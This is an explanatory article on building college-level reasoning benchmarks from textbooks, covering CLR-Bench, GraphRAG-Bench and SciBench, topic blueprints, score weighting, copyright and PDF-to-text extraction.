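# Building a college-level reasoning benchmark from textbooks

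## What a textbook benchmark is

A textbook benchmark is a set of test questions that researchers draw from university textbooks to measure how well a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, reasons about a college subject. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a benchmark dataset as a "curated selection of questions and answers" that gives an objective measure of performance. It contrasts this standard method with the informal one of chatting with a model to get an impression of what it knows. Most benchmarks are public, so other people can rerun the test to check the result.

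*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the right one. Nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so the score serves as evidence of it. How good that evidence is is called construct validity. For a textbook benchmark, the phenomenon is usually "college-level reasoning", but a model could score well for other reasons, such as remembering the book or guessing luckily.

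*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, describes automated benchmarks as a common tool that may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but that cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

A benchmark is made up of items. An item is one test question together with its answer key and any options. The stem is the part that poses the question. The key is the answer scored as correct, though it may be wrong because builders make mistakes. The wrong options are called distractors, and a good distractor looks plausible to someone who half knows the subject. An item is a closed question if the test-taker picks from the options or decides between true and false, and a constructed-response question if the test-taker has to produce the answer.

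### Why builders turn to textbooks

In their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that builders wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of them, reused existing benchmarks in 42.6%, took material from human exams and other existing sources in 38.2%, and had language models generate items in 31.2%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because only about a third of the benchmarks relied on a single source.

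Textbooks are useful for building benchmarks mainly because they already organize the subject. A benchmark samples from a much larger set of possible questions, and it is hard to know what the sample leaves out without an outline of that set, which a table of contents provides. For example, if an operating systems textbook has chapters on processes, memory and files, a builder can easily see that the benchmark has forty questions on processes and none on files. Textbooks are also usually written by experts who teach the subject. Many science and engineering textbooks have exercises at the end of each chapter, some with worked solutions, which a builder can turn into questions and answers with very little work.

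Textbook exercises may make poor benchmark items because they are written to teach, often for a reader who is assumed to have just finished the chapter. Bean and colleagues describe a similar problem with AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. They recommend writing new items over reusing old ones, partly because published questions may have been in models' training data. That is a reason not to copy exercises from a popular textbook, but the book is still useful as a guide to the subject.

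Builders can also follow a textbook's coverage of a subject but write their own questions. *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering* uses a 628-page undergraduate textbook, *An Infinite Descent into Pure Mathematics*. The model GPT-4o-mini wrote one question and answer for each page, of the sort a student might ask while studying alone. This method covers the book very evenly, but the textbook's author wrote none of the questions, so they may not reflect the author's expertise.

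The opposite choice is to use questions that teachers set, without a textbook. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) introduced a benchmark of homework and exam problems that university instructors had used repeatedly, with the instructors' own solutions, across more than 20 fields of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The best model tested at its release in February 2026, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview, scored 59.69%. Real students have already attempted these questions, which is an advantage, but their coverage depends on which courses they come from.

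### CLR-Bench and its five question types

Dong, Hong and colleagues released CLR-Bench in October 2024. It has 1,018 items on 16 subjects in computer science and artificial intelligence, including computer networks, database systems, computer architecture, cybersecurity and the ethics of computing. Experts drew up a hierarchy of topics and then collected questions to fit it, so an item normally has a broad label such as "Computer networks" and a narrower one such as "Routing and switching".

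Each item also has a gold rationale, a short explanation of why the keyed answer is correct, which GPT-4o drafted and experts corrected. Models must give both an answer and a rationale, so CLR-Bench has two scores, Q→A for the answer alone and Q→AR for the answer and rationale together.

The items come in five types, and the paper's appendix prints examples of each.

CLR-Bench has 217 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option. In the printed example, the test-taker must choose the option that "best describes the concept of monotonicity in a knowledge base". A knowledge base is a store of statements from which a program draws conclusions. The correct option, C, is that inference rules stay valid whatever information arrives later. One wrong option is that the rules apply only to current premises. The other two are, in effect, that new information can overturn old conclusions,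 which monotonicity rules out.

A multi-select question can have more than one correct option, and the test-taker must choose all of them. There are 111 such questions. An example is "Which techniques are used to analyze malware behavior?", with static, dynamic, behavioural and network analysis as the options. The first three are correct, so someone who picks only static and dynamic analysis has chosen no wrong options but has given an incomplete answer.

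True-or-false questions are the largest group, at 316. The test-taker judges a single statement, such as "A memory hierarchy provides unlimited fast memory as desired by programmers." The correct answer is "false." Unlimited fast memory is not available, so a memory hierarchy combines small fast memories with large slow ones.

In a fill-in-blank question, the test-taker supplies a missing word or phrase. CLR-Bench has 105 of these questions. The sample sentence concerns tf-idf, a formula that search engines use to weigh words. The blank stands for the component that "measures how frequently a term appears in a specific document", and the correct answer is "term frequency". There are no options to choose from, but the expected answer is short and fairly definite.

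The remaining 269 items are open-ended, so the test-taker answers in free text. The example is about high-speed routers, which pass data between networks. The test-taker must discuss why each input port keeps its own copy of the forwarding table, the list that determines where data goes next. According to the two-sentence answer key, a local copy lets each port look up the destination itself, which keeps a central processor from becoming a bottleneck. This type is the hardest to mark because a good answer could use quite different words from the key.

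Closed questions therefore make up 644 of the 1,018 items, or 63%. The overall score is an average over items, so types with more items have more weight. Dong and colleagues' published leaderboard covers 40 models from 2024 and earlier. Qwen2.5-72b-instruct has the highest overall Q→A at 64.05%, ahead of GPT-4-turbo at 63.31%. If each of the five types counted equally, Qwen would drop to third with 64.12%, behind GPT-4-turbo at 64.24% and Claude 3 Opus at 64.23%. Qwen's published lead over GPT-4-turbo amounts to only seven or eight items, and the re-weighted gaps to about one item or less, so neither order means much. Still, a builder who chooses to include 316 true-or-false questions and 105 fill-in-blank ones also influences the ranking, perhaps unintentionally.

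### GraphRAG-Bench

GraphRAG-Bench followed in June 2025. It has as many questions (1,018) and subjects as CLR-Bench and the same five question types, but it adds the text of 20 textbooks because it tests retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. In GraphRAG, the software first organises the material into a graph of linked concepts or passages, then searches the graph. CLR-Bench compares 40 models answering from memory, while GraphRAG-Bench compares nine ways of searching the textbooks, using the same model, GPT-4o-mini, for each.

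The two benchmarks very probably share their questions. The evidence is in the published scores. If GraphRAG-Bench has the same number of items of each type as CLR-Bench, every percentage should correspond to a whole number of points, or to a half where the marking allows half points. The scores of GPT-4o-mini without any retrieval look like this:

| Question type | Items in CLR-Bench | Score in GraphRAG-Bench | Points this implies |
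|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 217 | 81.11% | 176 |
| Multi-select | 111 | 76.68% | 85 (would be 76.58%) |
| True-or-false | 316 | 75.95% | 240 |
| Fill-in-blank | 105 | 74.29% | 78 |
| Open-ended | 269 | 52.23% | 140.5 |
| All | 1,018 | 70.68% | 719.5 |

The multi-select figure is off by a tenth of a point and looks like a misprint, since the overall 70.68% is only possible if the model earned 85 points there. The results cover twelve systems: the model alone, two older keyword-search methods and the nine GraphRAG methods. Of their 60 scores by question type, the other 59 all fit CLR-Bench's counts to within a hundredth of a percentage point. This is unlikely to be chance, because possible multiple-choice scores on 217 items are almost half a point apart. A random two-decimal figure would match one of them about one time in fifty, and all twelve do. The overall averages fit as well.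 For RAPTOR, the best method, weighting its five scores by CLR-Bench's counts gives the published 73.58%, while a plain average would give 74.38%.

The two papers very likely use the same questions. Both sets contain 1,018 items and split five ways in identical proportions, which would be unlikely if they had been collected separately. Both papers also print a question about the initial sequence numbers that a server sends when it opens a network connection, and the two questions read like parts of a single exercise. An item-by-item comparison of the data files is still needed to confirm the match.

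Even if the questions are the same, something else changed between the two benchmarks. GPT-4o got 202 of 316 true-or-false items right (63.92%) in CLR-Bench, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 240 of 316 right in GraphRAG-Bench. The marking rule cannot explain this gap of 38 items, because both benchmarks mark this type as right or wrong. The instructions to the model may have differed, or the builders may have corrected some answer keys in between. In either case, scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

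Another, unrelated benchmark called GraphRAG-Bench appeared in the same month, in *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It uses medical guidelines and novels from before the twentieth century, and its four levels of task range from looking up a fact to retelling a scene as a newspaper article. Xiang and colleagues had examined UltraDomain, an earlier benchmark with textbook material, and concluded that such collections often fail to capture how a field's concepts depend on one another. The orderly structure of a book's chapters may therefore be lost when the book is converted into data. Hugging Face's *GraphRAG-BenchMark* data page lists about 4,070 rows, so it cannot be the 1,018-question textbook set. Its account name matches the one on Xiang and colleagues' code repository.

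### The decisions a builder faces

The builder first chooses the books and sets the topic blueprint, a list of the topics the test must cover and the number of items for each. The builder then turns pages into items and checks for contamination, which is the presence of those items or close copies in a model's training data. Experts screen the remaining items for wrong answer keys and unclearly worded questions.

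Each question type raises its own scoring problem. Closed questions have a chance level, the expected score from random guessing, which is 50% for true-or-false. For multi-select questions, the builder must decide whether an incomplete answer earns partial credit. Constructed-response questions need a marker that can recognise a right answer in unfamiliar words. This is often a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. If the benchmark also grades rationales, the builder needs gold rationales and a rule for combining the answer and rationale marks. These problems must be settled before anyone can ask whether the different question types measure different kinds of reasoning.

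## Choosing the books: college level and representative coverage

Someone choosing textbooks for a benchmark wants questions that are at college level and cover the subject. People define "college level" and "cover the subject" in different ways, so a set of books can meet one definition of either term and fail another.

### Four meanings of "college-level"

An item might count as college-level because it comes from a college textbook, covers a topic that colleges teach, is hard for college students, or is hard for current language models. An item can have any of these properties without the others. A useful test case is CLR-Bench's true-or-false item on whether a memory hierarchy "provides unlimited fast memory as desired by programmers".

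The item very probably comes from a college textbook. *Memory Hierarchy Design* (2012), a set of slides for the fifth edition of the textbook *Computer Architecture: A Quantitative Approach*, begins with "Programmers want unlimited amounts of memory with low latency". Low latency means a quick response, so the item is close to a false version of that sentence.

Colleges teach memory hierarchy. In *Memory Hierarchy*, a set of course slides from Colorado State University, Malaiya asks how to build a memory that gives the "illusion" of being large, cheap and fast.

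It is less clear whether students would find the item hard. No physical device provides an unlimited amount of anything, so someone who has never taken the course could answer "false" because of the word "unlimited" alone. But a student who half remembers the lecture might recall that the hierarchy makes memory look both large and fast, and choose "true". Only students' answers could settle this, and Dong and colleagues did not collect any when they tested 40 models.

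Model scores are also weak evidence that the items are hard. GPT-4o did little better than guessing on CLR-Bench's true-or-false items, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini did far better on what are very probably the same items in GraphRAG-Bench, so something other than difficulty may have held GPT-4o's score down. Wrong answer keys and unclear question wording also lower scores, so Dong and colleagues are wrong to infer the dataset's "high quality and complexity" from the models' generally unsatisfactory scores.

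Problems that are hard for students can also be easy for models, and vice versa. For *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2025) tested GPT-4 on 105 original science and mathematics problems in the summer of 2023, with one of two calculation tools attached. With either tool, GPT-4 found the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0), a problem Davis and Aaronson thought even strong students would find challenging. But on eight multiple-choice questions about what an astronaut on the moon sees during an eclipse, which they thought an average high-school student should find easy, GPT-4 got two right with one tool and three with the other, while random guessing would get about one. Davis and Aaronson guessed that GPT-4 was at the level of a "middling undergraduate student" overall,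 though they tested no students either. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a benchmark builder still can't infer how hard an item is for students from how models do on it, or the reverse.

### SciBench's criteria and its ten books

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SCIBENCH*, are more explicit than most builders about what they wanted. Their benchmark, usually written SciBench, has 869 problems from physics, chemistry and mathematics textbooks. They set five criteria:

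- The problems should need a solid knowledge of the subject and complex numerical calculation.
- Detailed solutions should be available, so that researchers can see where a model goes wrong.
- Some problems should depend on a figure or diagram.
- The problems should be hard to find online or convert into text, which makes it less likely that models have trained on them.
- The problems should call for advanced methods such as calculus and differential equations, and not only arithmetic.

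Wang and colleagues then chose ten textbooks widely used in colleges. The last column below gives the accuracy on text-only problems of their best setup, in which GPT-4 saw a few worked examples and wrote Python code for the calculations.

| Textbook | Subject | Problems | With figures | Best setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fundamentals of Physics* | Physics | 142 | 43.0% | 28.77% |
| *Statistical Thermodynamics* | Physics | 83 | 0.0% | 34.33% |
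| *Classical Dynamics of Particles and Systems* | Physics | 66 | 4.5% | 23.40% |
| *Physical Chemistry* | Chemistry | 122 | 0.8% | 57.01% |
| *Physical Chemistry, Quanta, Matter, and Change* | Chemistry | 59 | 3.4% | 34.69% |
| *Quantum Chemistry* (McQuarrie) | Chemistry | 47 | 0.0% | 38.46% |
| *Quantum Chemistry* (Levine) | Chemistry | 41 | 0.0% | 44.12% |
| *Calculus: Early Transcendentals* | Mathematics | 161 | 67.7% | 38.10% |
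| *Probability and Statistical Inference* | Mathematics | 93 | 1.1% | 68.00% |
| *Elementary Differential Equations and Boundary Value Problems* | Mathematics | 55 | 0.0% | 44.00% |

The books meet the criteria unevenly. Only 9% to 22% of each book's problems have detailed solutions. Of the 177 problems with figures, 170 come from the calculus and general physics books, and four books have none.

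None of the five criteria concerns coverage. All four chemistry books are about physical or quantum chemistry, so organic chemistry, a large part of most chemistry degrees, is missing. The answer format may be one reason. Wang and colleagues mostly kept problems whose answer is a single number, because a program can mark those automatically, accepting anything within 5% of the correct value. Questions that ask for a reaction mechanism or a proof don't have such answers, so SciBench also leaves out much of a mathematics degree. It tests numerical problem solving in parts of three subjects, which is reasonable but narrower than "college-level science".

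### SciBench's scores, and what models can do now

The best overall score was 43.22%. The percentages for the individual books fit 252 right answers on 583 problems. Davis and Aaronson describe the original 2023 version of SciBench as having 695 textbook problems, 112 of them with worked solutions, which leaves 583 without. So the overall score very probably covers only the text problems without worked solutions. With 583 problems, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. On the problems with figures, the best score was 13.8%.

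Wang and colleagues also had a small set of problems from seven college exams that were not public. The instructor of one course, data mining, supplied the students' average marks. GPT-4 scored 64.44% on the midterm and 42.67% on the final, while the students averaged 80.18% and 72.71%.

The comparison is rough, partly because both of GPT-4's marks come from runs in which the prompt told it to reason step by step. Without that instruction, it scored 56 out of 90 on the midterm (62.2%) and 44 out of 75 on the final (58.7%), which narrows its gap to the students on the final from 30 points to 14. The students had also just taken the course, and the two exams have only 49 problems in total. Still, the comparison provides a kind of evidence that CLR-Bench lacks. It suggests that the exams were moderately hard for students who had prepared for them and harder for the best models of 2023.

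All of these scores are out of date. When GPQA, a multiple-choice science test written by experts with PhDs, came out in November 2023, GPT-4 got 39% and human experts got 70%. Two years later GPT-5.2 got 92%, according to *FrontierScience* (2026). GPQA and SciBench are different tests, but such a large gain on science questions makes it very likely that current models would also score far above 43% on SciBench.

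Models also score high on other well-known tests, which leaves little room to measure improvement. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected the published scores of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects with up to ten options per question, the average score was about 83%, with stronger models given more weight. The middle 80% of models scored within about 14 points of each other, so the test does little to separate them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the weighted average was about 92%.

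Some college material was hard for models in early 2026, when none of those tested reached 60% on the instructors' problems in *Classroom Final Exam*. The models could often answer the intermediate steps as separate questions, but they had difficulty keeping intermediate results correct through a long solution. Newer models have probably improved on that. A builder who describes a test as hard for current models should therefore date the claim and expect it to be outdated within a year or two, though a description of the college topics covered will stay accurate much longer.

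### Representative of what?

Whether a benchmark's books are representative depends on what they are meant to represent. One possible target is a curriculum, an official statement of what students should learn. Another is what colleges teach, which also depends on which instructors are available and what they like to teach. A third is the knowledge of the field, including results too new or specialised for any undergraduate course. Books that match one target perfectly can still match another poorly. For example, a curriculum may require a topic that many departments skip.

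Coverage is easiest to check against a single official syllabus. *PustakAI* (Sharma, Naik and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of questions designed to follow India's national syllabus for English and science in grades 6 to 8, so anyone can compare the questions with the syllabus and see what is missing. Colleges rarely share a syllabus, so builders of college benchmarks need another way to check coverage.

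One way to choose textbooks is to ask experts. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG-Bench*, started with over 100 publications in 16 subfields of computer science and "systematically identified the most representative 20 textbooks". They don't say what the books represent or how they compared them. CLR-Bench very probably shares its questions with GraphRAG-Bench, yet Dong and colleagues describe 16 textbooks behind it, one for each subject if they divide evenly. Experts may well have chosen good books in both cases, since they can spot that a popular book is out of date or weak on some topic, which sales figures wouldn't show. But another team couldn't repeat the choice or find out why a particular book was rejected. Publishing a list of the candidates, with a line on why each rejected book was left out, would fix most of this.

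Wang and colleagues appealed to wide use instead, but gave no figures for it. *Evaluating 21st-Century Competencies in Postsecondary Curricula with Large Language Models* (2026) takes its syllabi from Open Syllabus, a nonprofit archive of over 20.9 million course syllabi from around the world. A builder could use this archive to count how many syllabi in a subject assign each book. The counts would be fairly direct evidence of what colleges teach, but they would leave out colleges that keep their syllabi private and give a seminar of ten the same weight as a lecture course of five hundred. New books would start with a count of zero. A course may also assign only three chapters of a book.

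Curriculum guidelines describe what colleges should teach. In computer science, the main set is CS2023, from the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. CS2023 divides the subject into 17 knowledge areas, marks the topics that every graduate should know and suggests teaching hours for them. A builder could choose books that cover those topics and use the hours to decide how many items each topic gets. The result could differ considerably from a list drawn up by experts. For example, GraphRAG-Bench treats machine learning and computer vision as separate subjects, while CS2023 puts both under artificial intelligence. The extra weight on AI suits Dong and colleagues' aim of covering "computer science and artificial intelligence", but it would be a flaw in a test that claimed to represent a general computer science degree.

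Other builders start from the books they are free to use. For *EduQG*, Hadifar, Bitew and colleagues (2022) downloaded all the English material from OpenStax, a publisher of free college textbooks that educators write and review. This gave them 43,578 questions. They dropped subjects that need mathematical reasoning, such as physics, statistics and algebra, and kept only multiple-choice questions, which left 5,018 questions from 13 books. After further checks they had 3,397. The final set represents neither college teaching nor OpenStax's catalogue, but it didn't need to, because they wanted examples for training and testing programs that write quiz questions. Anyone who reuses it to measure college-level reasoning would be testing a very skewed selection of college subjects.

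Gupta (2025) used more of the catalogue for *OpenStaxQA*, drawing on 43 books in English, Spanish and Polish. Gupta describes its range as the physical sciences, engineering, business and the life sciences. OpenStax concentrates on introductory courses, so a builder who needs a book on a topic like compiler design would probably have to look elsewhere.

The least selective way to choose books is to take whatever is on the web. Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, crawled the web for books and ended up with 12,800, from which language models extracted about 650,000 questions. The resulting collection, TextbookReasoning, is a training set, not a benchmark, but it is an example of unplanned coverage. A language model also classified which books were at university level.

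| Subject | Books | Final questions | Questions per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and AI | 6,057 | 17,742 | 3 |
| Medicine and biology | 2,305 | 134,488 | 58 |
| Physics | 1,685 | 41,443 | 25 |
| Mathematics | 1,578 | 424,714 | 269 |
| Chemistry | 1,017 | 32,157 | 32 |
| Economics | 158 | 1,296 | 8 |

Computer science has 38 times as many books as economics, which surely reflects what people put online and not the relative size of the two fields. The questions are skewed toward mathematics instead, which has 12% of the books but 65% of the questions. Computer science has 47% of the books but under 3% of the questions. The main reason is that mathematics books are full of exercises. Over 60% of their passages contained a question that the model could extract, compared with about 5% in computer science. A balanced set of books would not have produced a balanced set of questions,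 so a builder has to check coverage again after extracting the questions.

### Copyright and permission

Copyright limits which books a builder can use and how much they can take from each. Gupta notes that legal concerns usually rule out scraping online textbooks.

SciBench uses commercial textbooks, and Wang and colleagues rely on fair use, the rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. They argue that the dataset is only for academic use and contains a small part of each book. For the exam questions, they got permission from the instructors. Courts judge fair use by weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original, so no number of problems is always safe to copy. A benchmark that took every exercise from a book would be harder to defend than one that took 50, so a builder who relies on fair use may have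 to include only a few problems from some chapters.

Fan and colleagues removed books whose metadata marked them as restricted. This is a weaker safeguard than getting permission, because people often post books they don't own and metadata can be missing or wrong.

Licensing is a bigger problem for GraphRAG-Bench than for CLR-Bench, because GraphRAG-Bench tests how well software searches the textbooks. Anyone rerunning the test needs both the questions and the text of its 20 books, which totals seven million words. An open licence is most valuable for this sort of benchmark. OpenStax's Creative Commons licences let other people copy and share the books under certain conditions, such as crediting the source.

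Writing new questions on a commercial book's topics carries much less legal risk than copying its exercises, because copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts or ideas. However, experts have to write these questions, which takes time.

### Content validity and the topic blueprint

Content validity is how well the items on a test match the subject it is supposed to cover. A test can lack it because it omits important topics, includes items about something else, or covers topics in the wrong proportions. Experts usually judge it by comparing the items with a description of the subject, and the most practical form of that description is the topic blueprint.

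Suppose an operating systems course spends 12 hours on processes, 9 on memory, 6 on files and 3 on security. A builder allocating 100 items by teaching time would write 40, 30, 20 and 10. Another builder might think security deserves more weight than its share of teaching time and give it 20. Either choice is acceptable, and readers can see it and argue with it. Without a blueprint, the proportions depend on which questions were easiest to find or write.

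*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark of models for use in education, takes some of its items from public tests: 196 from MMLU-Pro, 208 from C-Eval (a test of the Chinese curriculum), 200 on following instructions and 290 on mathematics. It balances the MMLU-Pro and C-Eval items across subjects, and the mathematics items across levels of difficulty. This prevents one subject from dominating, but it also gives minor subjects the same weight as major ones.

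Dong and colleagues built their blueprint for CLR-Bench, which they call a hierarchical topic graph, from the textbooks' tables of contents. Experts condensed the chapter titles into 82 topics, of which 16 are broad, 40 are narrower and 26 are narrower still. The graph links these topics in triples of the form (topic, has_subtopic, narrower topic), such as (Programming fundamentals, has_subtopic, Variable) and (Variable, has_subtopic, Constant). Since "has_subtopic" is the only relation, the graph is effectively a three-level outline.

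The experts then had to collect at least two questions of each of the five types for every topic, which comes to 820 items for 82 topics (2 × 5 × 82). CLR-Bench has 1,018 items in total, but not every type reaches the 164 (2 × 82) it needs.

| Question type | Items needed | Items in CLR-Bench | Topics that could have two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 164 | 217 | all 82 |
| Multi-select | 164 | 111 | 55 |
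| True-or-false | 164 | 316 | all 82 |
| Fill-in-blank | 164 | 105 | 52 |
| Open-ended | 164 | 269 | all 82 |

The 105 fill-in-blank items are enough for only 52 topics, so at least 30 of the 82 topics fail to meet the rule. True-or-false items are easy to write, and there are nearly twice as many as the rule requires, but they can't replace the missing item types.

This assumes that each item belongs to one topic. Dong and colleagues may have counted an item about constants towards "Variable" and "Programming fundamentals" as well. In that case, only the lowest-level topics in the outline need their own items. There could be as few as 40 of these, requiring 80 items of each type, and CLR-Bench could meet the rule. Whether it does depends on the outline's shape and how the items are spread over it. A table of the number of items for each topic and type would show whether it does, and every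 benchmark with a blueprint should include one.

Even if the rule holds, it doesn't give the 16 subjects equal weight. Programming fundamentals has ten of the 40 second-level topics, while the other subjects average two each. If each topic is counted separately, the rule would give programming fundamentals at least 110 of the 820 required items, or 13%, compared with about 6% for an equal share. The extra weight comes from how finely somebody divided the subject, although programming may deserve it. A textbook author who prefers short chapters could produce the same effect by accident.

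A blueprint also depends on correct labels. Dong and colleagues print the same question, about converting a database design into a table, under two labels, "Database systems" and "Cybersecurity". The "Cybersecurity" copy has a model explanation about encryption and a gold rationale about firewalls, so several items in the appendix appear to have been mixed up. Another printed item has no second-level topic. Such mistakes matter little for an overall score, but they could distort the score for a topic with only ten items.

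Ten items are too few for a reliable topic score. If a model gets about half of a topic's questions right, its ten-item score has a margin of error of around 30 percentage points. The two-per-type rule only ensures that nothing is left out, so a builder who wants to report that a model is better at networks than at databases needs far more items on each topic.

### How topic sizes change the overall score

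Topics with more items count for more in the overall score, as do question types with more items. If topic *t* has *nₜ* of the *N* items and a model gets a fraction *aₜ* of them right, the overall score is the sum of (*nₜ* / *N*) × *aₜ* over all topics.

The effect can be large when a model is much worse at one topic than at the rest. Dong and colleagues found that three strong models of 2024 had Q→AR scores of only around 12.5% on introductory AI and around 6.5% on ethics. Suppose a model scores 40% overall and 6.5% on ethics, and ethics makes up 5% of the items. If the builder raised that share to 15% and changed nothing else, the overall score would fall to about 36.5%.

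Weights can also change which model comes first. SciBench's best setup, GPT-4 with Python, was narrowly ahead of GPT-4-Turbo with an instruction to reason step by step. Here are the same results under three sets of weights:

| How the books count | GPT-4 with Python | GPT-4-Turbo, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| By number of scored problems (published) | 43.22% | 42.37% |
| All ten books equally | 41.09% | 39.88% |
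| By share of all 869 problems | 41.40% | 42.97% |

The order flips in the last row because of calculus. The calculus book supplies 161 of SciBench's 869 problems, or 19%, but most of them have figures, and only 42 of the 583 scored problems, or 7%, come from it. GPT-4-Turbo got 54.76% of those right and GPT-4 with Python got 38.10%, so raising the weight of calculus to 19% helps GPT-4-Turbo. The models did much worse on problems with figures, so the last row doesn't predict how they would do on all 869. All of these gaps are also small enough to be due to chance. But a reader who cares mostly about calculus would have good reason to prefer the second-place model, and can know this only because Wang and colleagues published a score for every book.

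## Turning textbook pages into test questions

To produce the number of items the blueprint specifies for each topic, a builder can copy exercises from the textbook, ask experts to write questions about its content, or have a language model write questions from its passages.

### Copied, expert-written and generated items

Copying the book's own exercises takes the least work, and those exercises have usually had years of use by real students. But they may be in a model's training data, and the book may not give the answers. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, collected end-of-chapter questions from OpenStax college textbooks in five subjects. In the 20 chapters per subject that they used for training, the book printed answers to 64% of the questions in microbiology, 62% in sociology, 51% in both chemistry and US history, and 23% in economics.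 Where an answer was missing, GPT-4o-mini marked responses from its own knowledge. That would be a bad idea in a benchmark, because the marks would be only as reliable as GPT-4o-mini's knowledge of the subject.

Experts can write new questions on any topic in the blueprint, including topics the book has no exercises on. For *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026), professors of graduate-level courses wrote 1,500 new multiple-choice questions on subjects such as linear algebra and probability, so that no model could have seen them in training. But writing questions is slow. At half an hour per item, one person would need about three months of full-time work to write a benchmark the size of CLR-Bench.

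CLR-Bench probably mixes copied, adapted and newly written questions. Dong and colleagues had experts "manually curate" questions while consulting textbooks, course materials and curricula, which could mean any of the three. The item that begins "Discuss why each input port in a high-speed router" reads like an end-of-chapter exercise, while the one on memory hierarchy looks like an altered sentence from a textbook. Labeling each item with its source would let readers check whether models do better on the copied ones.

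Model-generated questions are inexpensive and can cover every chapter, but they tend to be shallow unless the model is guided. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) generated multiple-choice questions on machine learning and finance from textbook chapters. They first removed the end-of-chapter exercises so that the model wouldn't reproduce them. When they asked the model directly for a question, the result often had little to do with the chapter. So they had the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first build a solution as a chain of steps, each applying a concept from the chapter, and then write a question that the chain answers. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, checked each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch.

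The method seems to work well. Experts who solved a random tenth of the items found wrong answer keys in 3% of the machine learning sample and none in the finance samples. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were also among the 12 models that Islam and colleagues tested. Questions may be easier for the model that wrote them, or that model may repeat a mistake it made in the key, so those two scores are hard to compare with the rest.

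A generated question may also be unanswerable from its source. *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2025) used a model to write 2.8 million questions from web pages, and for about 18% of them the model could not derive a reference answer from the page. Such questions still have some use in training, which is the dataset's purpose, but a benchmark item without an answer key is unusable. *BizCompass* (Hao, Wu et al., 2026), a business benchmark, draws on journal articles and textbooks for practitioners. To guard against this problem, its software attaches the exact source sentences that support each question, so a reviewer can check the item without rereading the whole article.

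### From PDF to text

Most textbooks reach a builder as PDF files. A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but often not which characters form a paragraph or which column comes first. Xiao and colleagues processed the 20 textbooks in GraphRAG-Bench in six steps:

1. **Page type.** Software measures how much text a page holds and how much of its area consists of images. If the page contains real text, a program called PyMuPDF extracts it directly. A scanned page is only a picture, so it needs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text. The software also records the page range of each chapter.
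2. **Layout analysis.** A model called LayoutLMv3 labels each region of the page as a title, paragraph, figure, table or decoration.
3. **Formula detection.** Another model draws a box around each formula in the running text and saves it separately, because OCR often garbles mathematics.
4. **Character recognition.** An OCR program reads the titles and paragraphs on the scanned pages.
5. **Reading order.** A tool called MinerU puts the pieces in the order in which a person would read them. Without this step, text from two neighbouring columns could run together.
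6. **Hierarchy.** The software arranges the text in a tree with four levels, which are book title, chapter, section and "knowledge content unit".

These steps produced the text that the GraphRAG systems search. The questions came from a separate process, but parsing errors can still lower the scores. For example, some questions ask for the output size of a neural network layer, and if the parser lost the formula, no search method could find it. All nine GraphRAG methods search the same text, so parsing errors probably affect the scores more than the comparison between methods.

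For SciBench, Wang and colleagues relied much more on people. Annotators collected each problem from the PDF, used Mathpix, an OCR tool for mathematics, to convert it into the typesetting language LaTeX, and checked that it compiled without syntax errors. This check catches a missing bracket but not a wrong symbol. If OCR turned √2/π into √2/2, the LaTeX would still compile, but the value would change from 0.450 to 0.707. Wang and colleagues also kept each problem's number in the book, so anyone who suspects an error can look up the original.

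Manual work is feasible for 869 problems, but it gets expensive when a benchmark needs new items every few months. Several 2026 projects therefore use software to transcribe the material and people to check the results. *JFinBench* (2026) uses Japanese financial certification exams, whose tables and answer forms are not preserved by ordinary text extraction. Its software transcribes each page, then compares how often each character appears in the transcript and in the PDF's own text. Differences reveal missing or invented text, but not text in the wrong order, since 12 and 21 contain the same characters. An AI coding agent then writes a program that splits each exam into items. A person checks every item and describes any problems in plain language, and the agent fixes them.

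Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveK12Bench*, applied a similar method to 200 Chinese high-school exam papers. A language model sorts the text into stems, options and answers, and corrects small OCR errors. The model may also change a number that was right, so the software displays each finished item as a web page for people to compare with the original exam. For the engineering benchmark in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), people also checked every extracted question, diagram and solution.

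### What automatic extraction yields

Nobody could check 12,800 books this way, so Fan and colleagues used software for every step of building their training set, TextbookReasoning. Anyone who extracts benchmark items automatically would face the same problems.

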